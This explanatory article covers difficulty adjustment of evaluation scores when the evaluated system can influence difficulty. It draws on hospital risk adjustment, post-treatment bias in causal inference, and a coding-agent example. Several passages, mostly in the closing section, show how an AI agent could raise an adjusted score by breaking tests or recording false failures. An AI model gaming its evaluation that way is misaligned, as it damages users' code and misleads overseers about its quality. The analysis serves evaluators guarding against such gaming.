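# Adjusting evaluation scores for difficulty when the evaluated system affects the difficulty

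## What a difficulty adjustment does and how a system can affect it

A difficulty adjustment corrects a score for how hard the tasks were. The evaluator compares the number of patients a hospital saved, or the number of programming tasks an AI system finished, with what a typical hospital or system would have managed on the same cases. Health statisticians call this risk adjustment or case-mix adjustment, and in the United States it affects how much the government pays clinicians.

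The adjustment assumes that the evaluated party did not affect the difficulty, which is often true. But hospitals affect how sick their patients become, and an AI agent that edits a code repository affects how hard the next edit will be. When the evaluated party can change the recorded difficulty, the adjustment gives biased estimates of its quality and can even reward it for doing damage.

### How evaluators build an adjusted score

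Raw scores mislead when systems get work of unequal difficulty. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base, which its maintainers merge or reject) from five AI coding agents. Maintainers merged 82.1% of the documentation changes and 66.1% of the new features. Perhaps documentation is easier to write, or perhaps reviewers are less strict about it, but in either case an agent that submits a lot of documentation has an advantage in overall acceptance rate. The agents did submit different mixes of work, with bug fixes making up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests and new features 52.5% of Claude Code's. Devin had the lowest overall acceptance rate, 61.6% against 77.9% for OpenAI Codex, yet its changes to tests were accepted more often than Codex's, 64.7% to 59.6% (a gap that did not reach the study's corrected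 threshold for significance).

An overall ranking can be the reverse of the ranking in every category. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021) compares early figures from China and Italy. In every age group, a smaller share of confirmed cases died in Italy than in China, but Italy's overall share was higher because most of its cases were people aged 60 and over.

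To correct for this, an evaluator first chooses difficulty features, which are recorded properties of the task or context that help predict how well a typical system would do. An obvious feature can be a poor predictor. For example, *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the number of edits a task needs is a poor guide to how hard coding agents find it, and that understanding the code matters more.

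Next the evaluator estimates the expected score, usually from the results of a reference population. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) describes how this works for Dutch hospitals. Analysts used about four million admissions from 2003 to 2009 to fit a logistic regression (a model that turns features into a probability) for each of 50 diagnosis groups, with features such as age, urgency of admission and other illnesses. If the model gives men aged 60 to 64 with pneumonia a 3% risk of dying, a hospital that admitted 200 of them has six expected deaths in that group. Summing over all groups gives the hospital's expected deaths. The standardized mortality ratio is observed deaths divided by expected deaths, so a hospital with 120 deaths where the model predicts 100 has a ratio of 1.2, which hospitals usually write as 120.

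The same arithmetic works for coding agents, except that there a high number is good. Suppose that a reference population of other agents solves 90% of easy tickets and 40% of hard ones (a ticket is a short written request for a fix or a feature), and that two agents get 100 tickets each:

| | Easy tickets | Hard tickets | Expected to solve | Solved | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
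| Agent A | 20 | 80 | 50 | 60 | +10 | 1.20 |
| Agent B | 80 | 20 | 80 | 70 | −10 | 0.88 |

Agent B solved more tickets, but agent A did better than a typical agent would have done with A's queue, and agent B did worse than a typical agent would have done with B's. The last two columns are both adjusted scores. Evaluators use differences and ratios, and some compute both, as in *Risk-adjusted outcomes in Medicare inpatient nephrectomy patients*, a study of kidney removals.

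Even when nobody can influence the difficulty, two adjusted scores may not be comparable with each other, because each compares a system with the reference population. Pouw and colleagues imagine two hospitals that give identical care. In both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of other patients die, while the reference rates are 6% and 2%. The first hospital, with 1,000 urgent patients and 4,000 others, has 190 deaths against 140 expected, a ratio of about 136 on a scale where 100 means deaths equal the expected number. The second, with 4,000 urgent patients and 1,000 others, has 160 deaths against 260 expected, a ratio of about 61.5. The effect was much smaller in the real Dutch data. Giving every hospital the average share of urgent patients changed the ratios by −2.6% to +5.5%, and none of the 61 hospitals changed performance category.

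### A coding agent and its failing tests

For example, a coding agent might work through a queue of tickets in one company's repository, with reviewers giving each finished ticket a quality score from 0 to 100. The repository has a test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the code still behaves as it should. The evaluator uses the number of failing tests as the difficulty feature. This seems sensible because when many tests already fail, an agent cannot easily tell whether its own change broke something.

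Suppose that reference agents leave the tests as they find them, score 80 points on average when every test passes, and score 2 points lower for each failing test. The evaluator therefore lowers the expected score by 2 points per failing test. This reduction for each extra unit of recorded difficulty is called the allowance. With ten failing tests, the expected score is 60, so an agent that scores 65 gets an adjusted score of +5.

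The ten failing tests may already have been failing when the company handed over the repository, in which case the agent coped rather well. Or every test may have passed at hand-over, and the agent broke ten of them on its first ticket and then struggled with the problems it had caused. An evaluator who counts the failing tests in the log at scoring time finds ten and awards +5 in both cases, even though a reference agent would have averaged 80 in the clean repository.

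### Three routes of influence

An agent that breaks tests increases the real difficulty of the work that follows. The standard medical example is in CMS's *Risk Adjustment and Risk Stratification in Quality Measurement* (2023), guidance from the agency that runs the US public health insurance programmes. A measure of hospital deaths may adjust for kidney failure, but CMS considers this wrong if poor hospital care caused the kidney failure. An agent can also affect difficulty without being at fault. The benchmark *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) deliberately includes coding tasks in which an early decision shapes the later steps, so the agent partly determines how difficult its own task is.

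The recorded difficulty can also rise when the actual situation hasn't changed. If a clinic's staff record more of the diagnoses its patients already have, the patients will look sicker on paper even though their health is the same. The clinic can do this because, as CMS notes, the most common data for building risk adjustment models are claims that the measured party itself reports. A manual from the Texas health insurer BCBSTX describes medical coding teams who check charts for accuracy and also "help optimize risk adjustment factor scores". More complete records may well be more accurate, but the party being evaluated still writes them. A coding agent could do something similar by changing the test runner's settings so that previously skipped tests appear in the log as failures, which would raise the failure count without the code being any worse.

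A system can also affect which cases enter the calculation without changing any of their features. *Adjustment for Social Risk Factors in a Measure of Clinician Quality* (Lipska, Altaf and colleagues, 2023) describes a US measure of unplanned hospital admissions among patients with several chronic illnesses. The measure reasonably excludes all time after a patient enters hospice care, but clinicians have some influence over when that happens, and so over which months count. A coding agent has the same kind of influence when it abandons a ticket or labels its work a draft.

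Pull-request data illustrate how much the choice of cases can matter. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests from the collection that Pinna and colleagues also used. Maintainers merged 6.2% of the 528 that Copilot submitted without a human co-author. More than half of those 528 were labelled work-in-progress in the title, and excluding them raises the rate to 13.3%. The paper's figures imply a merge rate of about 43% for all of Copilot's pull requests, counting those still open as not merged. Pinna and colleagues report 68.0% for Copilot, but they included only closed pull requests that came from repositories with permissive licences and had at least one review or comment from another person. The agent's work does not affect the licence, but it probably affects whether anyone comments on a pull request or closes it. The two totals are not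 enough to work out how much of the 25-point gap comes from each filter.

### Prior and affected features

A prior feature is a difficulty feature whose value is final before the evaluated system can act on it. An affected feature is one whose value the system can change, either by changing the quantity itself or by changing only its recorded value. The same quantity can be either kind of feature, depending on when the evaluator measures it. For example, the number of failing tests is a prior feature if the evaluator runs the test suite before giving the agent access, and an affected feature if the evaluator measures it at scoring time.

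Health evaluators mostly try to adjust for features that precede care. CMS advises that risk factors be present at the start of care. The admissions measure that Lipska and colleagues describe adjusts for patients' initial chronic conditions and ignores later changes, so that a clinician who keeps a patient's diabetes under control gets credit for it. *Addressing Missing Data in Patient‐Reported Outcome Measures (PROMS)* adjusts for patients' health before the operation when comparing surgical providers in the British National Health Service. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Quality Indicators*, on Dutch breast cancer care, uses baseline patient and tumour characteristics.

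A system can affect how a fact is recorded even if the fact came before the system's involvement. A patient's diabetes may predate the admission by twenty years, but if the hospital writes the diagnosis code, it can still change the value that enters the model. The recorded diagnosis is therefore an affected feature by the definition above.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether adjusting for a feature helps depends on how it is causally related to the other variables. Epidemiologists draw these relationships as arrows from cause to effect.

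A confounder affects both which system gets the task and the outcome. If managers send one agent to their messiest repositories, the causal diagram is choice of agent ← disorder at hand-over → ticket quality. Difficulty adjustment exists to deal with this case. Unless the evaluator accounts for the disorder, that agent will look worse than it is.

A mediator is a variable that the system changes and that in turn changes the outcome. For example, an agent can break tests while it works, and the broken tests can affect ticket quality. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the agent's effect. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) explains that this biases an estimate of the agent's whole effect.

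A collider is a variable with two causes. Conditioning on it, which means comparing only cases where it has the same value, makes those causes associated. The number of failing tests at scoring time is a collider because it depends on both the agent and the repository's disorder at hand-over. Suppose we compare only repositories with ten failing tests at scoring time. An agent that broke nothing must have received a repository with ten tests already failing. If the repository arrived clean, the agent must have broken things. Within this group, careful agents therefore tend to have repositories that started in worse condition, even if the company assigned repositories at random.

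The count at scoring time is therefore both a mediator and a collider, which cannot be identified from the data alone. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* points out that a variable can seem to meet the usual criteria for a confounder when it is really a common effect, or collider.

The study by Yu and colleagues contains a real example of this ambiguity. Within the same repository, maintainers merged Copilot's pull requests 36.2 percentage points more often when a human had co-authored them. Controlling for the number of commits (saved steps of work) cut the gap to 24.4 points. Among pull requests with several commits, the gap was 4.8 points, which the study could not distinguish from zero, but only 38 of those pull requests had no co-author, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. These results fit both diagrams. The paper attributes much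 of the original gap to unfinished single-commit drafts, which is plausible. But if co-authors help partly by adding commits until a change is fit to merge, the number of commits is a mediator, and controlling for it removes some of their help from the estimate.

### Which effect the evaluator wants to know

The total effect is the whole difference that a system makes to the outcome, including what it does by changing the difficulty. The controlled direct effect is the difference that it makes when the affected feature is held at a set value for every system. In the notation of Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, with $Y$ for the outcome, $x$ and $x^*$ for the two systems under comparison and $z$ for the set value of the affected feature:

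$$\text{total effect} = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\text{controlled direct effect at } z = E[Y_{xz}] - E[Y_{x^*z}]$$

For the agent that broke ten tests in a clean repository, the total effect relative to a reference agent is 65 − 80 = −15. The controlled direct effect at ten failing tests is 65 − 60 = +5, provided that a reference agent would score 60 in this repository if the number of failing tests were set to ten. The agent writes slightly better code than a reference agent under equal conditions, but it makes the conditions much worse by breaking tests.

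Pearl illustrates the choice between total and direct effects with a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. A health authority needs the total effect to know how much the drug helps the population, given how people actually use aspirin. It needs the direct effect, both with and without aspirin, to decide whether doctors should encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make the same distinction in a study that treats the age of the people infected as a mediator between country and death. The total effect is how changing the country from China to Italy would affect fatality. The direct effect is calculated separately for each age group and shows, for example, whether a patient aged 50 to 59 is safer catching the disease in China or in Italy.

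A company that plans to leave an agent alone in its repository for a month should ask for the total effect, because it will have to deal with whatever the agent breaks. The controlled direct effect is more useful to a company that restores a saved copy of the repository before every ticket. It should be taken at the number of failing tests in that copy, because an agent that does well in a repository with few failing tests may do badly in one with many.

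## How controlling for an affected feature biases the estimate

An evaluator who controls for the number of failing tests at scoring time usually gets neither the total effect nor the controlled direct effect. Statisticians have shown this for treatments in general, where the treatment is whatever a study compares (here, one agent with another). The standard reference is Rosenbaum's *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment* (1984). *Causal Inference* (2017), a survey of the field, credits Rosenbaum and, before him, Cochran (1957) with the main result: adjusting for a variable that the treatment may have affected, as if it preceded the treatment, generally biases the estimate of the treatment's effect. This practice is called post-treatment adjustment, and it includes both controlling for such a variable and selecting cases by it.

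### A linear model of the coding agent

Suppose a company assigns its repositories at random, some to a new agent (A = 1) and some to a reference agent (A = 0). Each repository arrives with some hidden disorder U, such as tangled code, which the evaluator doesn't record. V stands for other prior causes of failing tests that have no bearing on the quality of the work, such as tests that nobody has updated for years. U and V both average zero and are independent of each other. Then

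$$D = 10 + dA + U + V$$

$$Y = tA - bD - kU + \text{noise}$$

D is the number of failing tests at scoring time, and d is how many more tests the new agent breaks than the reference agent. Y is ticket quality, in points above or below a fixed baseline. Each failing test lowers Y by b points, and each unit of hidden disorder lowers it by k points. The difference between the agents that isn't caused by failing tests is t.

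Random assignment makes the two sets of repositories alike on average, so a plain comparison of average quality gives the total effect:

$$E[Y \mid A=1] - E[Y \mid A=0] = t - bd$$

Now suppose the evaluator controls for D with a linear regression, which estimates how the outcome differs between the agents at equal values of D. The evaluator can't see U, but D carries information about it, because D − 10 − dA equals U + V. The best linear guess at U is a fraction L of that sum, where

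$$L = \frac{\text{Var}(U)}{\text{Var}(U) + \text{Var}(V)}$$

L is close to 1 if tests fail mainly because of hidden disorder and close to 0 if they fail mainly for other reasons. Putting this guess in place of U gives the equation that the regression estimates:

$$tA - bD - kL(D - 10 - dA) = 10kL + (t + kLd)A - (b + kL)D$$

The evaluator interprets the coefficient on A, t + kLd, as the effect of the agent, but the total effect is t − bd.

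If t = 0, b = 0.5, k = 1, d = 2 and L = 0.5, the new agent breaks two more tests than the reference agent and is otherwise just as good. Its total effect on quality is 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1, but the adjusted estimate is 0 + 1 × 0.5 × 2 = +1, so the evaluator wrongly concludes that the agent raises quality. A larger sample doesn't correct the error, because the estimate converges to +1.

### The mediator and the collider

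The following table shows this example with the quality baseline set at 65 points. The last three rows cover only the repositories with 12 failing tests at scoring time.

| | Reference agent | New agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All repositories: failing tests at scoring | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| All repositories: quality | 60 | 59 | −1 |
| 12 failing at scoring: failing tests at hand-over | 12 | 10 | −2 |
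| 12 failing at scoring: hidden disorder | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 12 failing at scoring: quality | 58 | 59 | +1 |

Half of the two-point error comes from removing the mediated effect. The new agent breaks two tests, which lowers its score by one point, and comparing the agents at equal numbers of failing tests leaves out that loss. This moves the estimate from −1 to 0. If the evaluator wanted the controlled direct effect, 0 would be the right answer, because the agents are equally good when someone sets the number of failing tests to the same value for both.

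The other half of the error comes from conditioning on the collider, which moves the estimate from 0 to +1. Among repositories with 12 failing tests at scoring time, the reference agent's repositories started with one more unit of hidden disorder on average, which lowers its ticket scores by one point. The regression attributes that difference to the agents. This bias is an error whichever effect the evaluator wanted to estimate.

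The two parts add up to bd + kLd = d(b + kL). The factor b + kL is the allowance, because it is the drop in quality that goes with each extra failing test in the reference agent's results. The error in this model is therefore the number of tests the agent breaks times the allowance, here 2 × 1 = 2. An evaluator who computes expected scores from reference agents makes the same error without running a regression on the new agent. Reference agents average 58 at 12 failing tests and the new agent averages 59, so its adjusted score is +1. An agent that learns to maximize a score adjusted this way can raise it by breaking tests.

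The error changes sign with d. An agent that repairs two tests (d = −2) raises quality by one point, but its adjusted estimate is −1.

Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression*, proves a general version of the collider part for linear models. Once the researcher has blocked ordinary confounding of the treatment, the unintended bias in the treatment's coefficient comes from the biased coefficients on the affected variables. With a single affected variable, this bias equals the negative of the bias in that variable's coefficient times the treatment's effect on the variable. In the coding-agent model, a failing test actually lowers the score by b points, but its coefficient is −(b + kL), which is biased by −kL. The agent adds d failing tests, so the bias in the treatment's coefficient is −(−kL)d = kLd, as before.

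Shimokawa also analyses a case in which the treatment itself causes the hidden variable, so the hidden disorder need not be present at hand-over. An agent might write tangled code, which breaks tests and also lowers quality directly. Controlling for failing tests then removes some of the direct harm along with the harm that runs through the tests, because the number of failing tests partly reflects how tangled the code has become.

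### Why random assignment does not prevent the bias

Random assignment makes the agents' repositories comparable as whole groups. It doesn't make them comparable within a subgroup that the agents helped to form. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) proves this for variables that an AI system extracts after treatment, for example from conversations or session notes. With Z(a) for the value that the variable takes under treatment a, the comparison at Z = z identifies

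$$E[Y(a) \mid Z(a) = z] - E[Y(a') \mid Z(a') = z]$$

The first term averages over cases that reach z under treatment a, and the second averages over cases that reach z under a′. These are usually different cases. In the table above, for example, the new agent's repositories had arrived in better condition.

Pearl (2015), in *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables*, separates two questions that are easy to confuse, using an example in which education affects skill and skill alone determines salary. The first is whether salaries differ among people who were assigned different amounts of schooling and then reached the same skill level. They don't, because these people all have the same skill. The second is what people who now have that skill level would have earned with more or less schooling. Their salaries would have been different, because more schooling would have given them more skill.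 Pearl writes that researchers normally want the second answer and that he has never seen anyone pose the first as a research question in its own right.

In the coding-agent example, the two answers have opposite signs. Among repositories that end up with 12 failing tests, quality is 1 point higher for the new agent than for the reference agent. But if the reference agent had worked in the new agent's 12-failure repositories instead, they would have had 10 failing tests, the same hidden disorder, and a quality of 60 instead of 59. The new agent's effect on those repositories is therefore −1.

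If the evaluator instead controls for the number of failing tests at hand-over, the coefficient on A is t − bd, which is −1 in the example. The hand-over count is just as informative about hidden disorder, and the agent has had no chance to change it.

### Experiments that researchers spoiled in this way

Statisticians regard this as settled. *Post-Treatment Confounding in Causal Mediation Studies* (2021) calls the bias "well-known" and cites Rosenbaum for it. But Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found that political scientists often controlled for variables that the treatment could affect, even in experiments, where random assignment had already given them an unbiased comparison.

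A review of all 75 articles with an experiment that three leading political science journals published from 2012 to 2014 found that 35 (46.7%) conditioned on a variable that the treatment might have affected. Sixteen controlled for such a variable, 11 dropped or selected cases based on one, and eight did both. In nine articles, the researchers' own analysis showed that the treatment had affected a variable they conditioned on.

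The 46.7% is the share of articles with a risky practice, and the share with a wrong conclusion may be much lower. Montgomery and colleagues counted any variable that the treatment could plausibly have changed, as well as studies that merely lost participants after treatment. They concede that the practice probably made no difference in a few cases, such as an experiment that dropped seven of 248 subjects for not following instructions. However, they expected researchers to be most careful in experiments, and they cite an estimate that as many as four in five observational studies in top journals may have the same problem.

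To see how large the bias can be, they ran their own experiment in April 2017 with 1,234 participants recruited online. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a Colorado Supreme Court judge. For a random part of the sample, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants rated how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office, on a four-point scale, then placed her on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. They had placed themselves on the same scale before reading about her.

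Most participants leaned Democratic, and the mention of Trump lowered support for Eid by 0.214 points. Montgomery and colleagues then did what a reviewer might ask for, and took account of how far each participant's own ideology was from where the participant placed Eid:

| Analysis | Estimated effect of the Trump mention | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, no control | −0.214 | −0.301 to −0.127 |
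| Controlling for ideological distance | −0.057 | −0.138 to 0.024 |
| Only participants within one point of Eid | +0.257 | 0.132 to 0.382 |
| Only participants further away | −0.460 | −0.567 to −0.353 |

The distance is an affected feature because mentioning Trump made Eid seem more conservative, moving her average placement from 3.8 to 4.8. Among participants who felt close to her, those in the Trump group were therefore more conservative, with an average self-placement of 4.6 against 3.7 in the control group. The +0.257 estimate comes from comparing more conservative participants who had heard about Trump with more centrist ones who had not.

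Only the −0.214 estimate rests on random assignment. Part of the fall to −0.057 may well be real mediation, since some participants presumably turned against Eid because they now thought she was conservative. The experiment can't show how much is mediation and how much is bias. A researcher who reported −0.057 as the direct effect of Trump's name would have to assume that nothing unmeasured influenced both how people saw Eid and whether they wanted to keep her.

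Montgomery and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory game by Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015), in which players could help or hinder an authority who punished people for not contributing to a common pot. The original researchers had dropped groups in which the authority punished a contributor, and had controlled for players' behaviour in earlier rounds. The treatments could have affected both. One treatment restricted what players knew about each other's actions. When the authority drew a fixed salary, the estimated effect of this restriction was −0.575 without either adjustment, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. With both adjustments, it was −0.719, which was significant at that level.

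This is weaker evidence than the Eid experiment. The two estimates differ by 0.14, and each has a standard error of about 0.35, so the change of verdict reflects the threshold more than the size of the bias. The study's main result held in every version: players supported the authority less when its pay depended on the penalties it collected and everyone could see what it did.

Montgomery and colleagues also reanalyzed Broockman and Butler (2015), which had made no such adjustment, and added one to see what would happen. In the original experiment, legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them on a policy, and the letters raised approval of the legislator by 13.5 percentage points. The researchers had also asked people whether they remembered getting a letter, and 55% of those sent the policy letter did, as did 17% of the control group. Controlling for the answer cut the estimate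 to 7.4 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Dropping the people who had been sent a letter and didn't remember it raised the estimate to 23.2 points.

The number is higher because people who remembered a letter from their legislator tended to be those who already liked the legislator. Before the experiment, average approval of the legislator was 0.17 in the control group and 0.28 in the letter group, a gap that chance could explain. After the exclusions, the letter group's average pre-experiment approval was 0.56. Evaluators of AI systems risk the same bias when they keep only the runs in which a model gave a correct answer.

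### What a balance check can establish

Some researchers check whether the variable has the same average in both groups, and adjust for it if they find no significant difference. In a linear regression, the gap in averages is at least the right quantity to check, because the adjusted estimate equals the unadjusted difference in outcomes minus the slope on the variable times that gap. In the coding-agent example, this is −1 − (−1 × 2) = +1. If the agents really leave the same average number of failing tests, the gap is zero and so is the bias.

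*Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (2024) proposes a method that companies running large online experiments can use to make their estimates more precise. The method selects variables that are recorded during the experiment and whose averages the treatment doesn't change, then uses them in a linear adjustment.

Montgomery and colleagues warn against relying on such a check, partly because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still not be zero. Suppose the evaluator can establish only that the new agent breaks between half a test fewer and half a test more than the reference agent. With an allowance of one point per broken test, the bias could be up to half a point in either direction. That much bias may be tolerable if the agents differ by ten points, but it could make the comparison useless if they differ by a third of a point.

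Their other reason is that the treatment may raise the variable in some cases and lower it in others. An agent could break two tests in half of its repositories and repair two in the rest. The average number of failing tests wouldn't change, and a linear adjustment would still give the right average effect. But an evaluator who looked only at repositories with 12 failing tests would again be comparing repositories that started with different numbers of failing tests.

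### When leaving the variable out is also wrong

This bias is easy to avoid in a randomized experiment, because the unadjusted comparison is already unbiased. Without random assignment, the unadjusted comparison may be biased. Rosenbaum wrote that for observational studies "no single course of action is appropriate", since adjusting only for the prior variables can give a biased estimate, and so can adjusting for the affected ones as well, for different reasons.

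The coding-agent model shows how this happens. Suppose managers tend to give the new agent their messier repositories, so that its hidden disorder is g units higher on average, and suppose nobody counted the failing tests at hand-over. The plain comparison then gives t − bd − (b + k)g, because it blames the agent for the disorder and for the failing tests that came with it. Controlling for failing tests at scoring time gives t + kLd − k(1 − L)g. With the same numbers as before, where the true total effect is −1:

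| Extra disorder in the new agent's repositories (g) | Plain comparison | Controlling for failing tests at scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | −7 | −1 |

With one unit of extra disorder, the estimates with and without controlling for failing tests are both off by 1.5 points, in opposite directions. With less than one unit, the estimate without the control is more accurate. With two units, the estimate with the control is more accurate, though still off by one point. With four units, the estimate with the control is exactly right, but only because two errors cancel.

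Rosenbaum gives two circumstances in which adjusting for an affected variable may be advisable. One is when the variable can plausibly stand in for an important earlier variable that nobody recorded. For example, a study might have pupils' test scores from the second year of high school but none from before high school. Similarly, the number of failing tests at scoring time could stand in for the number at hand-over if the agents break few tests and the repositories differed a lot at hand-over.

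In the other circumstance, the groups differ widely on a later variable that the treatment shouldn't have changed much, such as hormone use in Rosenbaum's example. This difference suggests that the groups were unlike from the start. If the new agent's repositories turn out to depend on many obsolete software libraries, and the agent had no permission to change them, the managers probably gave it older code.

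In both circumstances, Rosenbaum expected researchers would need to try a range of assumptions about how much the treatment had affected the variable. For the coding agent, that means checking how the ranking changes if the new agent is assumed to have broken no tests, two, or five. If an evaluator has measured everything that influences both the tests and the quality, other methods can recover the direct effect.

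### Causal position and the date of measurement

The rule "never adjust for anything measured afterwards" is too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2025), in *Post-treatment problems*, use "post-treatment" only for variables that the treatment may influence, and point out that a variable measured after treatment need not be one of them. For example, a month after the agent has finished, an evaluator can count the tests that were failing at hand-over by running the test suite on a saved copy of the original repository. That count is a prior feature, provided that the agent couldn't alter the copy.

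In *The consequences of controlling for a post-treatment variable*, Vanhove (2021) simulated five causal positions that a later variable can have, with 100 cases per group and at least a thousand datasets per position. The examples in the table come from the coding agent and assume that there are no hidden causes.

| Position of the later variable | Coding example | True total effect | Average adjusted estimate |
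|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects it, and it has no other link to the outcome | Length of the agent's commit messages | 1 | 1.00 |
| The outcome affects it | Bug reports from users after release | 1 | 0.31 |
| The treatment and the outcome both affect it | Number of comments from reviewers | 1 | −0.38 |
| It is a mediator | Failing tests at scoring | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| It affects the outcome, and the treatment doesn't affect it | A server outage during the work | 1 | about 1 |

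Adjusting for the outage helps by making the estimate more precise. In one of Vanhove's simulated datasets, adjusting for such a variable cut the standard error from 0.24 to 0.15. Adjusting for the length of commit messages doesn't bias the estimate but makes it less precise, raising its spread from 0.14 to 0.18. For the mediator, the adjusted estimate of 1.00 is the correct direct effect, because Vanhove's simulation has no hidden common cause like U.

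*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses causal diagrams to sort variables in the same way. Its bad controls include any variable that a mediator affects, because controlling for that variable partly controls for the mediator. Adjusting for the number of red warnings on the project's dashboard instead of the failing tests therefore still biases the estimate if failing tests produce the warnings.

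Like Vanhove, they find no bias from adjusting for a variable that the treatment affects but that has no other connection to the outcome. Pearl's note calls this a pure descendant of the treatment and shows that the usual adjustment formula gives the right answer for it. But one hidden common cause of the variable and the outcome is enough to make the variable a collider. For example, commit messages might be longer in tangled code because there is more to explain. Tangled code also lowers quality, so message length would no longer be safe to adjust for.

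Cinelli and colleagues also describe a case in which adjusting for an affected variable removes a bias. Suppose the evaluator has quality scores only for the tickets that reviewers chose to read. Reviewers prefer important tickets and short descriptions, and some agents write longer descriptions than others. A ticket's importance also affects the quality of the work. Among the scored tickets, the agent and the ticket's importance are associated, because both influenced whether a reviewer read the ticket. Controlling for description length breaks this association, because the agent affects the reviewers' choice only through that length. The adjusted estimate holds for the tickets that reviewers read but may not hold for the rest.

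A variable that the outcome affects, such as later bug reports, is a bad control even though it isn't on any path from the agent to the outcome. The one exception is that the evaluator can still use the adjusted comparison to test whether the agent's effect on quality is zero, because if it is, controlling for bug reports won't create the appearance of an effect.

Controlling for a feature can also bias the estimate when the feature is measured before treatment. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) quote Rosenbaum's later book (2002), which sees "little or no reason to avoid adjustment" for a variable that describes subjects before treatment. They dispute this view with two diagrams, both of which also appear among Cinelli and colleagues' examples of bad controls.

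Controlling for a feature recorded before the agent is chosen can still bias the estimate if that feature is a collider. Suppose a manager labels each ticket's difficulty before choosing an agent. The manager's confidence in the new agent influences both the label and the choice, while disorder in the code influences both the label and the quality of the work. Before any adjustment, disorder is unrelated to which agent gets the ticket. Among tickets with the same label, the two become associated, which biases the comparison of agents.

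In the other diagram, the prior feature influences which agent gets the ticket and has no other link to quality. Suppose the day of the week and hidden disorder in the code both influence the assignment. The disorder already biases the plain comparison. Controlling for the weekday removes harmless variation in the assignment, so disorder accounts for more of the remaining variation, and in linear models the bias grows. Neither problem arises when the company assigns tickets at random, because neither the manager's confidence nor the disorder can then influence which agent gets the work.

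## When the adjustment rewards damage

If the adjusted score determines what an agent gets, such as its fee, next contract or training reward, a biased adjustment can give the agent an incentive to do damage. In the linear model of the coding agent, each failing test lowers ticket quality by 0.5 points, but the evaluator, using a fit to the reference agents' results, allows 1 point for each. An agent that breaks two extra tests loses 1 point of quality while its expected score falls by 2, so its adjusted score rises by 1. If it leaves the code alone and only makes two more failures appear in the log, it loses no quality and its adjusted score rises by 2.

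### Three sizes of allowance

Write λ for the allowance and b, as before, for the quality that each failing test really costs. Breaking d tests changes the adjusted score by (λ − b)d, and adding m false failures to the record changes it by λm. With b = 0.5, the agent's adjusted score changes as follows:

| Allowance per failing test | Break two tests | Repair two tests | Record two false failures |
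|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |

If the allowance is smaller than the loss in quality that damage causes, damage still lowers the agent's adjusted score, but by less than the harm. If the two are equal, neither damage nor repairs change the adjusted score, because the agent is scored only on its controlled direct effect. If the allowance is larger than the loss, damage raises the adjusted score and repairs lower it. False entries raise the adjusted score whenever the allowance is above zero, because they lower the expected score without lowering quality.

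### Why fitted allowances tend to be too large

In the linear model, the failing test itself accounts for only half of the 1-point allowance. The other half comes from the hidden disorder that tends to accompany failing tests. The full point is still right for predicting how a reference agent will do in an unfamiliar repository. But breaking a test doesn't make the rest of the code more disordered, so an agent that breaks one gets a full point for half a point of added difficulty.

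*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in university admissions. A university predicts applicants' college grades from their school grades and their scores on the SAT, a standardized admissions test. An applicant's background affects both the SAT score and the college grades, so the weight that an ordinary regression gives to the SAT is not the effect of raising one's SAT score. The paper includes a test on partly simulated data in which the SAT had no effect on college grades, and the regression still estimated an effect. An applicant could then take a preparation course and raise the prediction without doing any better at college. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) calls this gaming, as opposed to improvement. The coding agent benefits from a low prediction rather than a high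 one, but the regression makes the same mistake.

The fitted allowance can also be too small. If well-run teams write stricter tests, a failing test is partly a sign of good code, and the allowance may understate how much failing tests lower the score. Random errors in counting failing tests also shrink the allowance. But evaluators usually choose difficulty features because they correlate with many kinds of trouble, so the allowance is probably too large more often than too small.

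One response is to use a smaller allowance than the one that best fits the data. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study decision makers whose data become less informative the more the decision depends on them, and conclude that they should commit to underusing the data. Their slides, *Improving Information*, compare the best rule with the rule a decision maker may reach by repeatedly adapting to the data that the current rule produces. The best rule is less sensitive to the manipulable data. It requires commitment because, once the data are in, the decision maker would do better by giving them more weight. An evaluator who refits the allowance every quarter to get the best predictions has not made that commitment.

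A smaller allowance can also be unfair to agents that get harder repositories. Reference agents average 58 in repositories with 12 failing tests. If the evaluator cuts the allowance to 0.5, the expected score there is 59, so an average agent given such repositories looks one point worse than it is.

### Effort and the risk of detection

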